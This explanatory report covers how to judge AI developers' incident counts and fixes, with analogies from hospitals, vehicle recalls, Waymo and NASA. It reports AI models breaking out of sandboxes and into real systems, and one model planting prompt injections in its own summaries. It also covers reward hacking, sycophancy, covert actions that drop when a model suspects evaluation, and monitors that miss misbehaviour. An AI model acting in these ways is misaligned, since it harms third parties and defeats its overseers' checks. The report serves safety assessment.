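Here w and s are the numbers of incidents that an assessor would expect from a weak and a strong developer, k is the number observed, and e is about 2.718. The table shows how the answer for three incidents changes with the expected numbers.

| Assumption | Expected from a strong developer | Expected from a weak developer | Chance that the process is weak |
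|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.5 | 2 | 78% |
| Twice the exposure | 1 | 4 | 44% |
| Strong developer reports 80% of its incidents, weak one 30% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 41% |
| Both of these changes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 36% |

Doubling the amount of testing raises a strong developer's chance of having exactly three incidents from 1.3% to 6.1%. A weak developer's chance hardly changes, because three incidents are about as likely when two are expected as when four are. An assessor who does not know that testing has doubled will put the probability that the developer is weak at 78%, when it should be 44%.

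Differences in reporting distort the comparison even more. The weak developer has four times as many incidents as the strong one, but it detects and reports so few of them that the public sees only one and a half times as many. If it reported 20% of its incidents instead of 30%, both developers would publish an average of 0.4 a year, and the public couldn't use the counts to tell them apart. Below 20%, a higher count would be evidence of the stronger process.

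The same arithmetic applies to a clean record. In the basic case, a year without incidents lowers the chance that a developer is weak from 20% to about 5%. If a weak developer reports only 30% of its incidents, a year without reports lowers that chance only to 17%. A lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence of safety when a company does not look hard for incidents or does not publish what it finds.

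The example also assumes that the incidents are independent. If all three came from one incorrect setting, it may be more accurate to count them as one event. In the basic case, a single event in a year puts the chance of weakness at 18%, slightly below where it started, because a weak developer would usually have had more. That estimate is too low if the setting stayed wrong for months and nobody checked it, because the formula leaves out how long the problem lasted. The way incidents are counted can therefore change the estimate from 78% to 18% without any new information about the developer's controls.

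### Evidence from hospitals on reporting and safety

Medicine has more experience with this problem than AI, because hospitals have collected staff reports of errors and injuries for decades. Researchers have compared those reports with other evidence about what happened to patients.

Voluntary reports miss most of what goes wrong. In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) examined the records of 795 patients at three American hospitals. Trained reviewers looked for clues to an injury caused by medical care, such as an order for a drug that reverses an overdose, and read further when they found one. They identified 354 such injuries, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had captured four. If the hospitals had improved their reporting enough to capture 40, their combined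 count would have risen tenfold with no change in how safely they treated patients.

Teams that report more errors may be better run. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared the rates of detected medication errors in eight hospital units with the results of a staff survey. Edmondson had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. A second researcher, who observed the units without knowing their error rates, found that staff in the units with more detected errors discussed mistakes more openly. Edmondson's explanation is that people hide fewer of their errors when they do not fear punishment. However, eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden.

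In a much larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) concluded that reporting rates should not be used to assess how safe a hospital is. They drew on 5.9 million reports from English acute hospitals over a decade. About 70% of the reported incidents had done the patient no harm. They found no significant association between hospitals' reporting rates over one year and mortality or patient satisfaction. However, hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims per bed, and staff reported more where they trusted that reports would stay confidential.

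A high count is therefore poor evidence that an organization is unsafe, but the English data do not support treating it as a sign of good safety. Those data are also only correlations, and a hospital's mortality depends on many things besides its errors. A nurse can report an error to a national system in confidence, whereas an AI developer publishes under its own name, where customers, investors and litigants can read the report. Developers are probably under more pressure to stay quiet, which makes a low count even harder to interpret.

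The details of the incidents are more useful than the total. An assessor can ask what share the developer found itself and what share it learned about from victims, journalists or government testers. A developer that finds most of its own incidents, including ones that harmed nobody, at least has monitoring that works some of the time. Anthropic's record is mixed by that measure. It found all four break-ins before any victim it could reach complained, but it looked only because of another company's disclosure.

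### Databases, press reports and very large numbers

People outside a company often rely on public databases, which mainly collect press reports. These databases are good for finding examples but bad for comparing developers. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, along with their 4,743 reports, and warned that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. An incident is included only if someone writes about it and someone else submits the article, and a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each. The number of reports per incident ranged from 1 to 58, which reflects press interest more than harm.

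The database has tried to correct for this by inviting official responses from the companies involved. According to Richards and colleagues, only 5.8% of the new incidents since it began doing so have a response. For the rest, an assessor must rely on outside accounts that usually leave out the technical cause.

Entries also depend on what the editors are researching. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton, an editor of the database, had noticed reports of manipulated videos around the country's election and worked backward through the local news. The batch also contains a cluster of driverless car incidents, several involving Waymo. Atherton cautions that such concentrations do not measure how often a country or company has problems.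 The database also lists incidents by the date they occurred, and some in this batch go back to 2020 and 2021. A chart of new entries by month would mix old events with recent ones, and it would miss several incidents with AI agents from the end of July, which the editors processed after the cutoff.

Changes in company policy can also produce clusters. On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehavior from the previous six months. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI released them with a new framework for publishing such cases sooner, even when the company has not yet explained or fixed them. A graph of OpenAI's disclosures would jump in September because of the framework. The cases also differ in size. One of the six could be counted as one incident or as 27, because it covers 27 occasions during training when an unreleased model, while summarizing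 its work so that a later copy could continue, wrote instructions into the summary that acted as a prompt injection.

The largest number in circulation is the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills reported for Axios in September, citing unnamed sources. That total includes both failed and successful attempts to get past a safeguard, and covers internal testing as well as real-world events. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Mills gives the example of Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of the runs in one set of tests. Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not complete the task without escaping.

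The total number of incidents is still useful, because even provoked misbehavior shows what a model can do when it cannot finish a task honestly. But a developer that provokes its models and records every attempt will have a far higher total than one that does neither. To compare them, an assessor would have to exclude the attempts that were provoked or that a control stopped, then divide the number left by the hours of work in which such incidents could have happened.

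## Testing whether the fix worked

After an incident, a developer usually announces a fix. If the behavior returns, the fix may have missed some affected systems, or it may have reached them all and not worked. In product safety, "recall effectiveness" covers both how many affected products receive the remedy and whether the remedy removes the defect. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees household goods such as toys and furniture, defines the term just as broadly in *Recall Effectiveness*, listing mitigating the hazard alongside notifying consumers and encouraging them to act. Most published figures, however, measure only how many products received the remedy.

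### How many products receive the remedy

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the agency's formula for cars:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

A recall's completion rate counts vehicles as remedied if an inspection found that they did not need the repair. It also deducts scrapped vehicles from the total. If a carmaker recalls 1,000 vehicles, repairs 600, and reports that owners have scrapped another 200, the completion rate is 600 out of 800, or 75%, although only 60% of the recalled vehicles were repaired. That is reasonable if the 200 really were scrapped, but NHTSA cannot verify the carmaker's figures for repairs or deductions.

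NHTSA (2026) reports average completion rates of 61.5% for recalls from 2021, 72.7% for 2022, 67.0% for 2023 and 73.4% for 2024. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives a rate of 65.8% for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, weighted by the number of vehicles in each recall. About a third of the vehicles therefore still had the defect more than a year after the repair became available. The main reason is the age of the vehicles. The rate is around 87% for those up to three years old, and it falls as cars change hands and owners stop taking them to dealers. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices. Because the rates depend so much on owners, NHTSA is reluctant to conclude from them that any carmaker did better than another.

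CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 cases closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. That figure includes goods still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops, which are much easier to recover than goods in people's homes. The nonprofit Kids In Danger found that only 22% of children's products recalled in 2022 had been returned, repaired or destroyed, WHIO-TV reported.

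GAO has criticized CPSC for relying on the correction rate alone, since a single measure may not show how well a recall worked. Recalling firms also send CPSC monthly reports that include any injuries after the recall, according to CPSC's *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025). Those reports could help show whether the remedy removed the hazard, but many are missing. For recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020, GAO found that only 61% of firms had filed more than three-quarters of their reports.

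The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks companies to verify that a recall reached the right people. In what its regulations call an effectiveness check, the company contacts the pharmacies, hospitals and others that received the product and confirms that they got the notice and acted on it. The recall strategy sets how many of them the company must contact, from all of them at level A to 10% at level C, 2% at level D and none at level E. This check can confirm that a hospital sent its infusion pumps back for repair, but not that the repaired pumps work. FDA's separate quality requirements for device makers, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require them to review whether their corrective actions were effective.

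Getting a fix to every user is a smaller problem for most AI developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone within hours, although copies that people have already downloaded will keep the flaw. The main question is then whether the fix works.

### Ford's cameras and Tesla's Autopilot

A completed repair can leave the defect in place, as happened with Ford's rearview cameras. In 2021 Ford recalled about 228,000 US vehicles whose cameras could show a blank image, and dealers updated the software. In January 2023 Ford replaced that recall with one covering about 383,000 vehicles. Owners who had already had the first repair needed to come back for another, even though their vehicles had counted as repaired in the first recall's completion rate.

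NHTSA had also been investigating how Ford handled an earlier camera recall, from September 2020, of about 620,000 vehicles. The agency concluded that Ford had recalled vehicles with faulty cameras too late and had given it inaccurate or incomplete information. In a consent order (a negotiated settlement) announced in November 2024, Ford accepted a penalty of up to $165 million and agreed to review its recalls from the previous three years. The order also puts the company under independent oversight until at least November 2027.

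Ford issued three more camera recalls in 2025, covering 1.08 million, 1.46 million and 1.45 million US vehicles, according to NHTSA. Drivers saw a similar blank, frozen or distorted image each time, but the causes differed, so the similarity doesn't prove that three more remedies had failed. Some of the recalls may even have resulted from better checking. Tarantas News' *Ford ends 2025 with record recalls but touts quality gains* attributes a significant share of Ford's recall work that year to corrections of earlier repairs under the agreement with NHTSA.

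In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles with Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. NHTSA had found that the system did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road. Tesla's remedy was an update sent over the internet that added warnings and other checks. In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the recall was adequate. It cited its own tests of updated cars and crashes in vehicles that already had the update. It soon counted 20 such crashes. NHTSA also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it, so a car with the update could still lack part of the protection. The query was still open more than a year later.

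To judge whether the update worked, an assessor would need the number of crashes per mile with Autopilot engaged, before and after the update. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that it failed, because it could have prevented many others. The opt-in feature is easier to judge. Careless drivers can switch it off, so it is unlikely to protect against them.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

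Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, owns all the cars in its recalls and can update them itself. On October 17, 2025, NHTSA began looking at how the cars behave around school buses. Its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that a car stopped or stopping for a bus could start moving again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

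Waymo finished updating all the cars on November 17, more than three weeks before it filed the recall on December 10. When it announced the recall, the company said its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 since the start of the school year, the latest on December 1, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Education Week (2026) reported that the district's count had reached 23 by late January.

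One later incident suggests why a software update might not have been enough. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened in Austin on January 12. A Waymo car with no passengers correctly stopped for a school bus, then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

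The car behaved as in the earlier incidents, but at least part of the cause was different. The car had detected that it might need to wait, and a remote worker gave it the wrong answer. If other incidents followed the same pattern, better software for detecting buses would not have prevented them. The fix would also have needed to address what the remote worker could see and whether one wrong answer should be enough to set the car moving. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

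On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the company's fleet according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. The total is hidden in the public filing. The query will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and NHTSA has not reached a conclusion.

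Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that share depends partly on how long each period was. If the agency's count covered three months of school before the update and six months after it, an update with no effect would leave two-thirds of the incidents in the second period. An update that halved the rate would leave half of them there, or more if Waymo had added cars. The finding does show that the fix was incomplete, because a complete one would have left almost no incidents in the second period.

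Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record the incident and the police to act on it. A better measure would be how many times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus and how often they failed to wait. Waymo presumably has the data to calculate this.

Two later Waymo recalls began with a different remedy, restrictions on when and where the cars could drive. In the first, which covered 3,791 driving systems, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. In the second, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's record of the recall shows that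 Waymo restricted freeway driving before it had identified the root causes, and decided on June 8 to conduct the recall. Such restrictions can work immediately because they keep the car away from the hazard, but they leave the defect in place. A period without incidents while they apply is therefore no evidence about the software. That evidence can come only from tests or from lifting the restriction.

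### Kinds of fix for a language model

AI developers can similarly change either the model or what surrounds it. The simplest fix is to change the prompt, which takes minutes and can be very effective. When Anthropic replayed moments from the Claude Opus 4.7 break-in with nothing changed, the model acted against the real company's website in about 69% of the re-runs. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

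The original prompt falsely described the model as having no internet access. Anthropic now asks testers to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet". But a result for one model in one situation may not carry over to others. A prompt change is also easy to undo, as happened in July 2025 when a code update restored Grok's old instructions.

Filters block particular inputs or outputs. They fail when a request takes a form their builders did not expect, and they do nothing where they are switched off. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main break-ins. It had left such filters off during the tests to measure what the models could do. An assessor told that a filter stops a behavior should therefore ask where the filter runs.

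Monitors watch what an agent does and either stop it or alert someone. A monitor can miss misbehavior, and people can ignore its alerts. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the transcripts of the break-ins. The live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behavior. The offline monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident for the same reason an older monitor missed most of it. The live monitors' success is only limited evidence that the fix works, because Anthropic built the monitors after the incidents and tested them on cases it already knew about.

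Retraining changes the model itself, so it is the only one of these fixes that could remove the tendency everywhere the model runs, but its effects are hard to predict. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. One reward, intended as a fix, was meant to encourage honesty, but the model had learned to exploit it by piling on disclaimers.

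Retraining that penalizes whatever a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide the behavior instead of stopping it. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid encouraging this. If alerts drop after this kind of retraining, the behavior may be rarer, or the monitor may be missing more of it. To tell which, an assessor needs a second measure that wasn't used in the training.

The developer can also change the environment, for example by cutting off internet access or repairing a training task that rewards cheating. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. This kind of fix fails when the model finds another way out, as OpenAI's models did through an unknown software vulnerability, or when engineers miss one of the environments. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for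 about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

Developers often apply several of these fixes at once. By the end of August, Anthropic had added explicit limits to prompts, strengthened isolation and introduced live monitoring. Combining fixes is sensible protection, but if the incidents stop, nobody can tell which change was responsible. This matters when the company later relaxes one of the controls because nothing has gone wrong.

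### OpenAI's sycophancy rollback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o excessively flattering, is a useful case because the company's remedy, restoring the previous version, sounds foolproof.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. A week later, it reported that its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

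The rollback quickly removed the update that had caused the jump in ChatGPT's sycophancy, but it left whatever sycophancy the earlier version already had. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that in tests designed to draw out sycophantic replies, the most recent version of GPT-4o gave them 14.5% of the time and GPT-5 less than 6%. Because the tests deliberately provoked the behavior, these are not rates in ordinary use, but they show that GPT-4o still had a substantial tendency toward sycophancy months after the rollback.

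The fix reversed the bad update but only returned sycophancy to its level before that update, so whether it worked depends on what OpenAI was trying to fix. OpenAI's decision to measure sycophancy before release was the more lasting fix, because those measurements could also catch the next bad update.

### How many clean runs are enough

Fixes for rare failures are hard to test. Anthropic's first search, for example, found break-ins in only six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, even if a fix did nothing, there would be a 96% chance of seeing no break-ins in 1,000 test runs, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the fix worked.

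To work out how many runs are enough, let p be the chance of a failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)^n. We can reject a particular value of p, at the usual 95% standard, if it would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, for small p:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a test produces no failures in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, for example, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Dividing 3 by a given failure rate shows roughly how many clean runs it takes to rule out that rate.

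| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| The original rate, 6 in 141,006 | About 70,500 |
| Half the original rate | About 141,000 |
| One-tenth of the original rate | About 705,000 |

About 70,500 runs without a break-in would support the claim that the break-in rate is lower than it was, but not that it is much lower. A developer would need ten times as many to support a claim that it cut failures by 90%. If one break-in occurs during testing, the developer needs about 111,500 runs in total to show that the rate is below the original.

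Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the original failure rate is known exactly. The same rate could easily have produced three or ten failures instead of six. One way to allow for this is to calculate the chance that all six failures would come before the fix if the fix had no effect. The developer needs about 91,000 clean runs after the fix to bring that chance below 5%. Four of the six failed runs also belonged to a single incident, and counting three incidents instead of six runs raises the requirement to about 242,000 clean runs.

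The new runs must also match the old ones in tasks, length and opportunities to do harm. This is hard to arrange when a developer makes several fixes at once. Suppose it retrains the model and also seals the test environment off from outside systems. A hundred thousand clean runs would then be good evidence that the seal holds, but almost no evidence about whether the model still tends to attack real systems when it can. Reopening the connection to find out would put outsiders at risk.

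### Recreating the incident

Developers can get around both problems by building a simulation in which the failure is much more likely. If a model misbehaves in most runs, a few dozen runs are enough to show whether a new version is better.

After its break-ins, Anthropic built hacking exercises that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave the models access to a simulated internet that was meant to look real. It tested whether they would take severely harmful actions, such as publishing a malicious software package or attacking a third party's service. Claude Mythos 5 did so in roughly 80% of the runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. A difference that large can be detected without tens of thousands of runs. It suggests that the newer models are less reckless, though the problem is far from fixed. Anthropic suspects that changes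 in training explain the improvement, but it could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident.

A second experiment shows that the improvement also depends on the situation. Anthropic took transcripts of the real incidents, stopped them just before a harmful step, and let different models choose what to do next. In re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. But at a similar point in the research model's transcript, Opus 5 went ahead nearly every time. An assessor who saw only the first result would have concluded that Opus 5 was fixed. These re-runs covered a single turn and started from another model's actions, so they are weaker evidence than a full run.

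A more basic problem is that a model may recognize the simulation. In Anthropic's tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may have attacked because they concluded that nobody could get hurt, in which case they would have stopped on a real network. But Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was breaking into real systems. If the newer models tend to conclude that they are in a simulation whenever that lets them continue, the 30% rate could carry over to real targets. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world.

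A model may also behave well because it recognizes an alignment test, which would make a failed fix look successful. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its users. The rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation. They found that this awareness itself reduced covert behavior, so it may explain part of the improvement.

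Developers can partly test whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by varying how real the situation looks. In re-runs of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the model was on the real internet. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. If a supposedly fixed model misbehaves less as the evidence of real consequences grows, its harmful actions in obvious simulations are less worrying. But if it behaves worse as the signs of a test disappear, its good test results overstate how well the fix works.

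## What research finds about organizations that repeat their failures

A developer can repair one flaw completely and have a similar failure a year later, because the repair changed the model but not the organization. Management researchers have tried to measure whether organizations learn from failure, meaning that they fail less often after earlier failures. Most of the evidence comes from cars, aircraft, rockets, drugs and hospitals, where records go back much further than in AI.

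### Voluntary and forced recalls

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) found that carmakers' voluntary recalls led to a larger drop in later forced recalls than recalls forced by a regulator did. The study covered every recall between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. Either result was plausible beforehand, because people might look harder into problems they have decided to tackle, while the shock of a forced recall might break old habits. Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least part of the difference to companies learning more shallowly when someone else makes them act.

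This doesn't prove that carmakers learn less because a recall is forced. Carmakers that wait for an order may learn little from any recall. A carmaker that gets quicker at recalling cars voluntarily will also face fewer forced recalls, even if its cars have as many defects as before.

Outside events can also help prompt a voluntary recall. According to Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business, researchers who analyzed 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 found that 73% came in clusters. On average, a cluster formed after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 recalls following the first. The researchers suggest clustering as one possible reason companies delay recalls. AI disclosures also clustered in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for break-ins, though no regulator had ordered it to.

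*The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013) tracked injuries as well as recalls for 27 makes of car from 1995 to 2011. Injuries are closer to what a regulator cares about. Larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. Reliability improved more at companies whose models shared parts, designs or factories, since those companies could apply a lesson from one model to the others. It improved less at brands with a strong reputation for quality, possibly because their managers treat a recall as an aberration.

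### Airlines and the variety of causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether experience with single-cause or multiple-cause accidents does more to prevent later ones. In a single-cause accident in 1995, a Delta flight attendant was badly hurt in turbulence because she had not sat down when the pilot told everyone to. Investigators found six causes for a 1997 Southwest accident, including birds in an engine, a takeoff that the pilot aborted improperly, and a flight attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.

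They sorted the causes of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997 into 23 categories. They then measured how varied the causes were with a standard index:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. The index is 0 if all causes are of the same kind and about 1.39 if four kinds are equally common. The researchers tested whether airlines with more varied causes over the previous three years had fewer accidents and incidents in the following year, after allowing for their size, age, profits and number of earlier events.

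Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes had fewer of them afterwards. The average rate was 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events went with 0.88 fewer per 100,000 departures, or 22% of the average. The same increase in variety across all of an airline's events went with 1.66 fewer, or 41%. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that a varied record makes it harder to blame the pilot and look no further. Airlines with more varied records also had fewer pilot errors afterwards, which fits that explanation, though the pilots themselves may have learned more from the variety.

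One executive described two accidents at the same airline within a year. In the first, a pilot decided to take off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics who had checked an engine warning forgot to replace the covers on the engine drives, and both engines lost oil in flight. The accidents had nothing obvious in common, but when the airline looked further, it found that its culture heavily emphasized leaving on time and that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying.

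The case illustrates the theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's distinction between single-loop and double-loop learning. Single-loop learning corrects an error within the existing rules and goals, for example by retraining the pilot and giving the mechanics a checklist. Double-loop learning also involves questioning the rules and goals, in this case whether punctuality should count for so much. If an AI developer's agent escapes through a wrong network setting, correcting the setting is single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the developer would also ask why tests start before anyone has checked the settings, and whether the release schedule leaves time to check them.

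The airline research also found that having had more errors of a particular type did not make later errors of that type rarer. The exception was accidents with a single cause, where each earlier error of a type was associated with about 16% fewer later errors of that type. Most serious AI incidents have several causes, so an assessor should not assume that a developer gets better at preventing a failure simply by repeating it.

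### Near misses and fading lessons

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and retained that knowledge longer.

Organizations often count a near miss as a success. In an interview for the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai compared two space shuttle flights. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission went ahead normally, and NASA counted it as a success and did little to follow up on the warning. In early 2003, insulation broke off during the launch of Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed with its crew of seven. The investigation that followed recommended 29 changes.

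Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet use the term "spurious success" for a good outcome from a process that did not work as intended, according to Forbes' *Is Fail Fast Strategy a Non-Starter for Women and Minorities* (2021). If an expired password is all that stops an agent from deleting a database, the developer has had a spurious success. Comparing the thoroughness of the developer's investigation of that event with that of its investigations of real damage would show whether it responds to the weakness or only to the harm.

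The lessons organizations learn from disasters can fade. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed this idea from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies. Of the 146 companies in the sample, 48 had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, according to UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, an FDA refusal of approval or a new boxed warning on the label. Afterwards the companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles connected to new clinical trials. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from innovation to safety, but the shift wore off over time.

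Patents measure managers' attention only indirectly, and a company that has just lost a drug may simply have less money for new ones. Still, the researchers attribute forgetting to familiar causes that can also affect an AI developer, including staff turnover, reorganization, new leaders, pressure from investors and a long stretch without a serious error. A control that works a month after an incident may lapse within a year because the person who ran it has left, so it is worth checking more than once.

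### Doubts about the statistics

Much of this research may overstate how well organizations learn. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, noticed that statistical studies usually find strong learning, while researchers who observe organizations directly usually find little. They traced part of the disagreement to a flaw in the common method of predicting the next outcome from running totals of past successes and failures.

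Suppose every rocket launch has a 1% chance of failing, whatever happened before. Between one failure and the next, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes grows. Among launches with the same number of past failures, the one that fails is therefore always the one with the most past successes, so the method will show successes making failure more likely. Since the failure rate isn't actually rising, the estimated effect of past failures has to offset this. Past failures then appear to make failure less likely, just as they would if the organization were learning from them.

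Bennett and Snyder generated random data of this kind, in which nobody could have learned anything. In one set of 1,000 attempts with six failures, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, a statistically significant result. A related problem made results statistically significant nearly half the time, instead of the expected 5%. They then used a different method to study how the outcome of one real liver transplant affected the next few. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failure made another more likely, as one would expect if a lasting weakness caused both.

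They list the rocket and airline studies among those that used similar methods, but did not rerun them. The criticism applies more strongly to the rocket study, because it relies on exactly these running totals. The airline study used a three-year window, and its main finding may well hold because it concerns how varied the causes were, not how many accidents there had been. Strategy Science (2026) gave the critique its annual award, and the award committee concluded that without the proposed corrections, qualitative studies are more informative than the large statistical ones.

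The qualitative studies are discouraging. Bennett and Snyder cite 2003 research by Tucker and Edmondson on how hospital nurses respond to process failures. The nurses met these failures constantly, and the hospitals were not learning from them. For example, a nurse who finds a supply cupboard empty can borrow from the next ward, which helps the patient but leaves the cupboard empty for the next shift. Edmondson has also asked executives how many failures in their organizations deserve blame. They usually say 2% to 5%, but admit that 70% to 90% are treated as blameworthy, so many go unreported.

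If most organizations don't learn from failure, a repeat incident is weaker evidence about a developer than it seems. It still shows that the developer failed to prevent a known kind of failure, but most of its competitors might have done the same, so it may not set that developer apart. A developer that has one serious incident and then demonstrably avoids another is more unusual, and an assessor can learn more from how it avoided the second.

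### Normalization of deviance

People can also repeat a failure because they no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the Challenger disaster. A practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because people repeatedly follow it and nothing terrible happens.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of the space shuttle Challenger. For years before the accident, NASA's engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets, and had documented it openly. Each time a shuttle came back safely, they took it as further evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Engineers at first had to show that a flight was safe, but as the launch schedule slipped, the burden of proof gradually reversed, and by January 1986 those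 who wanted to delay a launch had to show that it was unsafe. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against flying because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail. They were overruled, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

According to Vaughan, the managers sincerely believed the Challenger launch was safe and followed their procedures. They did not knowingly put the schedule ahead of the astronauts' lives. An assessor who finds that an AI developer completed every required review therefore cannot conclude that its controls are sound, because reviewers may have accepted slightly more risk each time.

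Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are in a similar position. They name four mechanisms:

- Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, and it makes safety tests look like delays.
- False assurance arises when a company treats a release without a disaster as proof that both the model and its tests were sound.
- What Vaughan called structural secrecy means that warnings get lost between teams, without anyone needing to hide them.
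- Independent oversight is weak because developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies.

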